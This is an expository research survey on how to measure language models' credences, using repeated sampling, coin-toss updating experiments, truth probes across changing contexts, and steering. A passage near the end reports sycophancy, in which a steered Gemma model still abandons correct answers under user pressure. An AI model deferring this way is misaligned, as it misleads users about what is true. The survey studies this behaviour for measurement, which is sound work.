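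If the model first gives "Uzbekistan" a probability of 0.8, the probability it gives "Uzbekistan" for its second answer should also average 0.8. That probability could rise to 0.9 after a first answer of "Uzbekistan" if it fell to 0.4 after any other answer, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. In the experiment, the averages drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues point out that stable averages are necessary for coherence but don't prove it.

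They suggest that the stable distribution is the model's true belief, which it can't access immediately, but their accuracy results are evidence against this. On a test of common sense, the distribution from repeated answering was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model simply answered the question. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given separately reduced the drift and restored the accuracy to 78%. Without those answers, the model may partly have been producing a plausible list of letters. A distribution's stability therefore doesn't show that it measures the model's credence correctly.

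### The same credence with different amounts of evidence

Two people can have the same credence and update it differently on the same evidence. Suppose both begin with no idea of a coin's bias, then one sees one head in two tosses and the other sees 20 heads in 40. Both should now give heads a credence of 0.5, but another head should move the first person's credence to 0.6 and the second person's only to 0.512.

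*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight models give an existing estimate when they see new evidence. Nine models received the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, and then received new tosses. The estimate should carry the weight of 64 tosses in both cases, but it carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses with the list and 9 to 151 with the count. If 75% of the original tosses landed heads and only 25% of 16 new ones do, a model that gives the original results their full weight should lower its estimated chance of heads from 0.75 to about 0.65. With a weight of 9 tosses, the estimate would fall to 0.43, and with a weight of 151, only to 0.70.

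Larger models did no better on this test. But when models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 in either form. Models that reason in text may therefore update correctly in that text even if the activations a probe reads before the reasoning do not.

Li and colleagues also used steering to give models the estimate that a list of tosses would have produced. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses undid the effect, but an irrelevant passage of the same length did not. Steering can therefore give a model a degree of belief without the resistance to new evidence that should go with it. A researcher who produces the right change in a model's answer by steering along a truth direction should also check how the model responds to what it reads next.

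### Truth probes as the context changes

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tracked how truth probes' scores changed as premises were added to a prompt. They used Llama 2 and OLMo models that are now old. One question was when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during that hemisphere's winter, and the probe scored each proposed answer.

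The table gives average scores from a logistic probe that the researchers trained without premises on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Premises in the prompt | Answer the premises support | Answer they contradict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The scores moved in the right direction when the prompt labeled the premises correct, and moved less but in the same direction when it labeled them incorrect. This could be reasonable, because the premises were general facts that the model may have already learned. But unrelated premises and strings of random characters typically moved this probe's scores about as much as the relevant premises. Training probes with premises present roughly halved these errors.

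An intervention gives better evidence that the truth direction is involved in updating. Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of the premises towards "false" in the 13-billion-parameter model. The scores of answers that the premises supported fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and the scores of answers that the premises contradicted rose.

In longer conversations, scores can follow what a speaker asserts instead of the evidence. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual answers from false ones. They included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, so that the probe wouldn't just detect which answer the model was supposed to give. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI claimed that chakras have spiritual power. Afterward,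 the probe still scored answers about basic science correctly, but it scored false answers about chakras above true ones.

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation over a change of belief, which a person might also undergo during a long conversation. Two further results suggest that they are right. First, when two AIs argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Anyone who knows who speaks next can predict the direction of these changes, so a credence that changed this way would violate the martingale property. Second, the scores changed much less when the same kind of content appeared in a story.

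The score can change without new evidence. In *Not One Belief*, a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions a second time. Among the questions that the model got wrong both times, a probe trained on its first answers gave a higher score on the second attempt for 79 of 80. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer, so it seemed to track the model's final answer, whether right or wrong. This pattern did not hold up on new questions for four other models.

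A probe's scores can reverse in a new context even if the model still encodes which statements are true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting the original probe's scores alongside those of a new probe trained in that context. If the new probe separates true statements from false ones, the model still encodes the difference, but in a different form.

A model can also defer to a user while its truth signal stays much the same. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering Gemma 3 along a truthful direction made its answers more accurate but hardly reduced how often it abandoned them under user pressure. Steering along a separate deference direction did reduce how often it abandoned them.

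### Separating evidence from deference

A researcher could distinguish updating from deference by varying a source's reliability. She would first record a probe's log-odds for statements about obscure towns, then add the source's report that each statement is true, along with its track record on similar questions. The table shows how a credence of 0.3 should change.

| How often the source is right | Correct shift in log-odds | New credence |
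|---|---|---|
| 75% | +1.10 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 25% | −1.10 | 0.125 |

If the score only follows the claims in the prompt, it will rise in all three cases. Repeating one report shouldn't change the log-odds, but a second, independent report from a source that is right 75% of the time should add another 1.10. It also shouldn't matter whether the source is the user or somebody equally reliable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) makes a similar comparison using models' answers, attributing the same false claim to different sources.

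If the activation contains the report and the track record, a probe could pass all these tests by giving the estimate an observer would make from them, even if the model doesn't use them. The researcher should therefore offer the model bets before and after each report. When a report triples the odds, the highest penalty the model accepts for a mistake should triple. If the credence was 0.3 before the report, for example, the penalty should rise from 0.43 to 1.29 points for each point the model stands to win.
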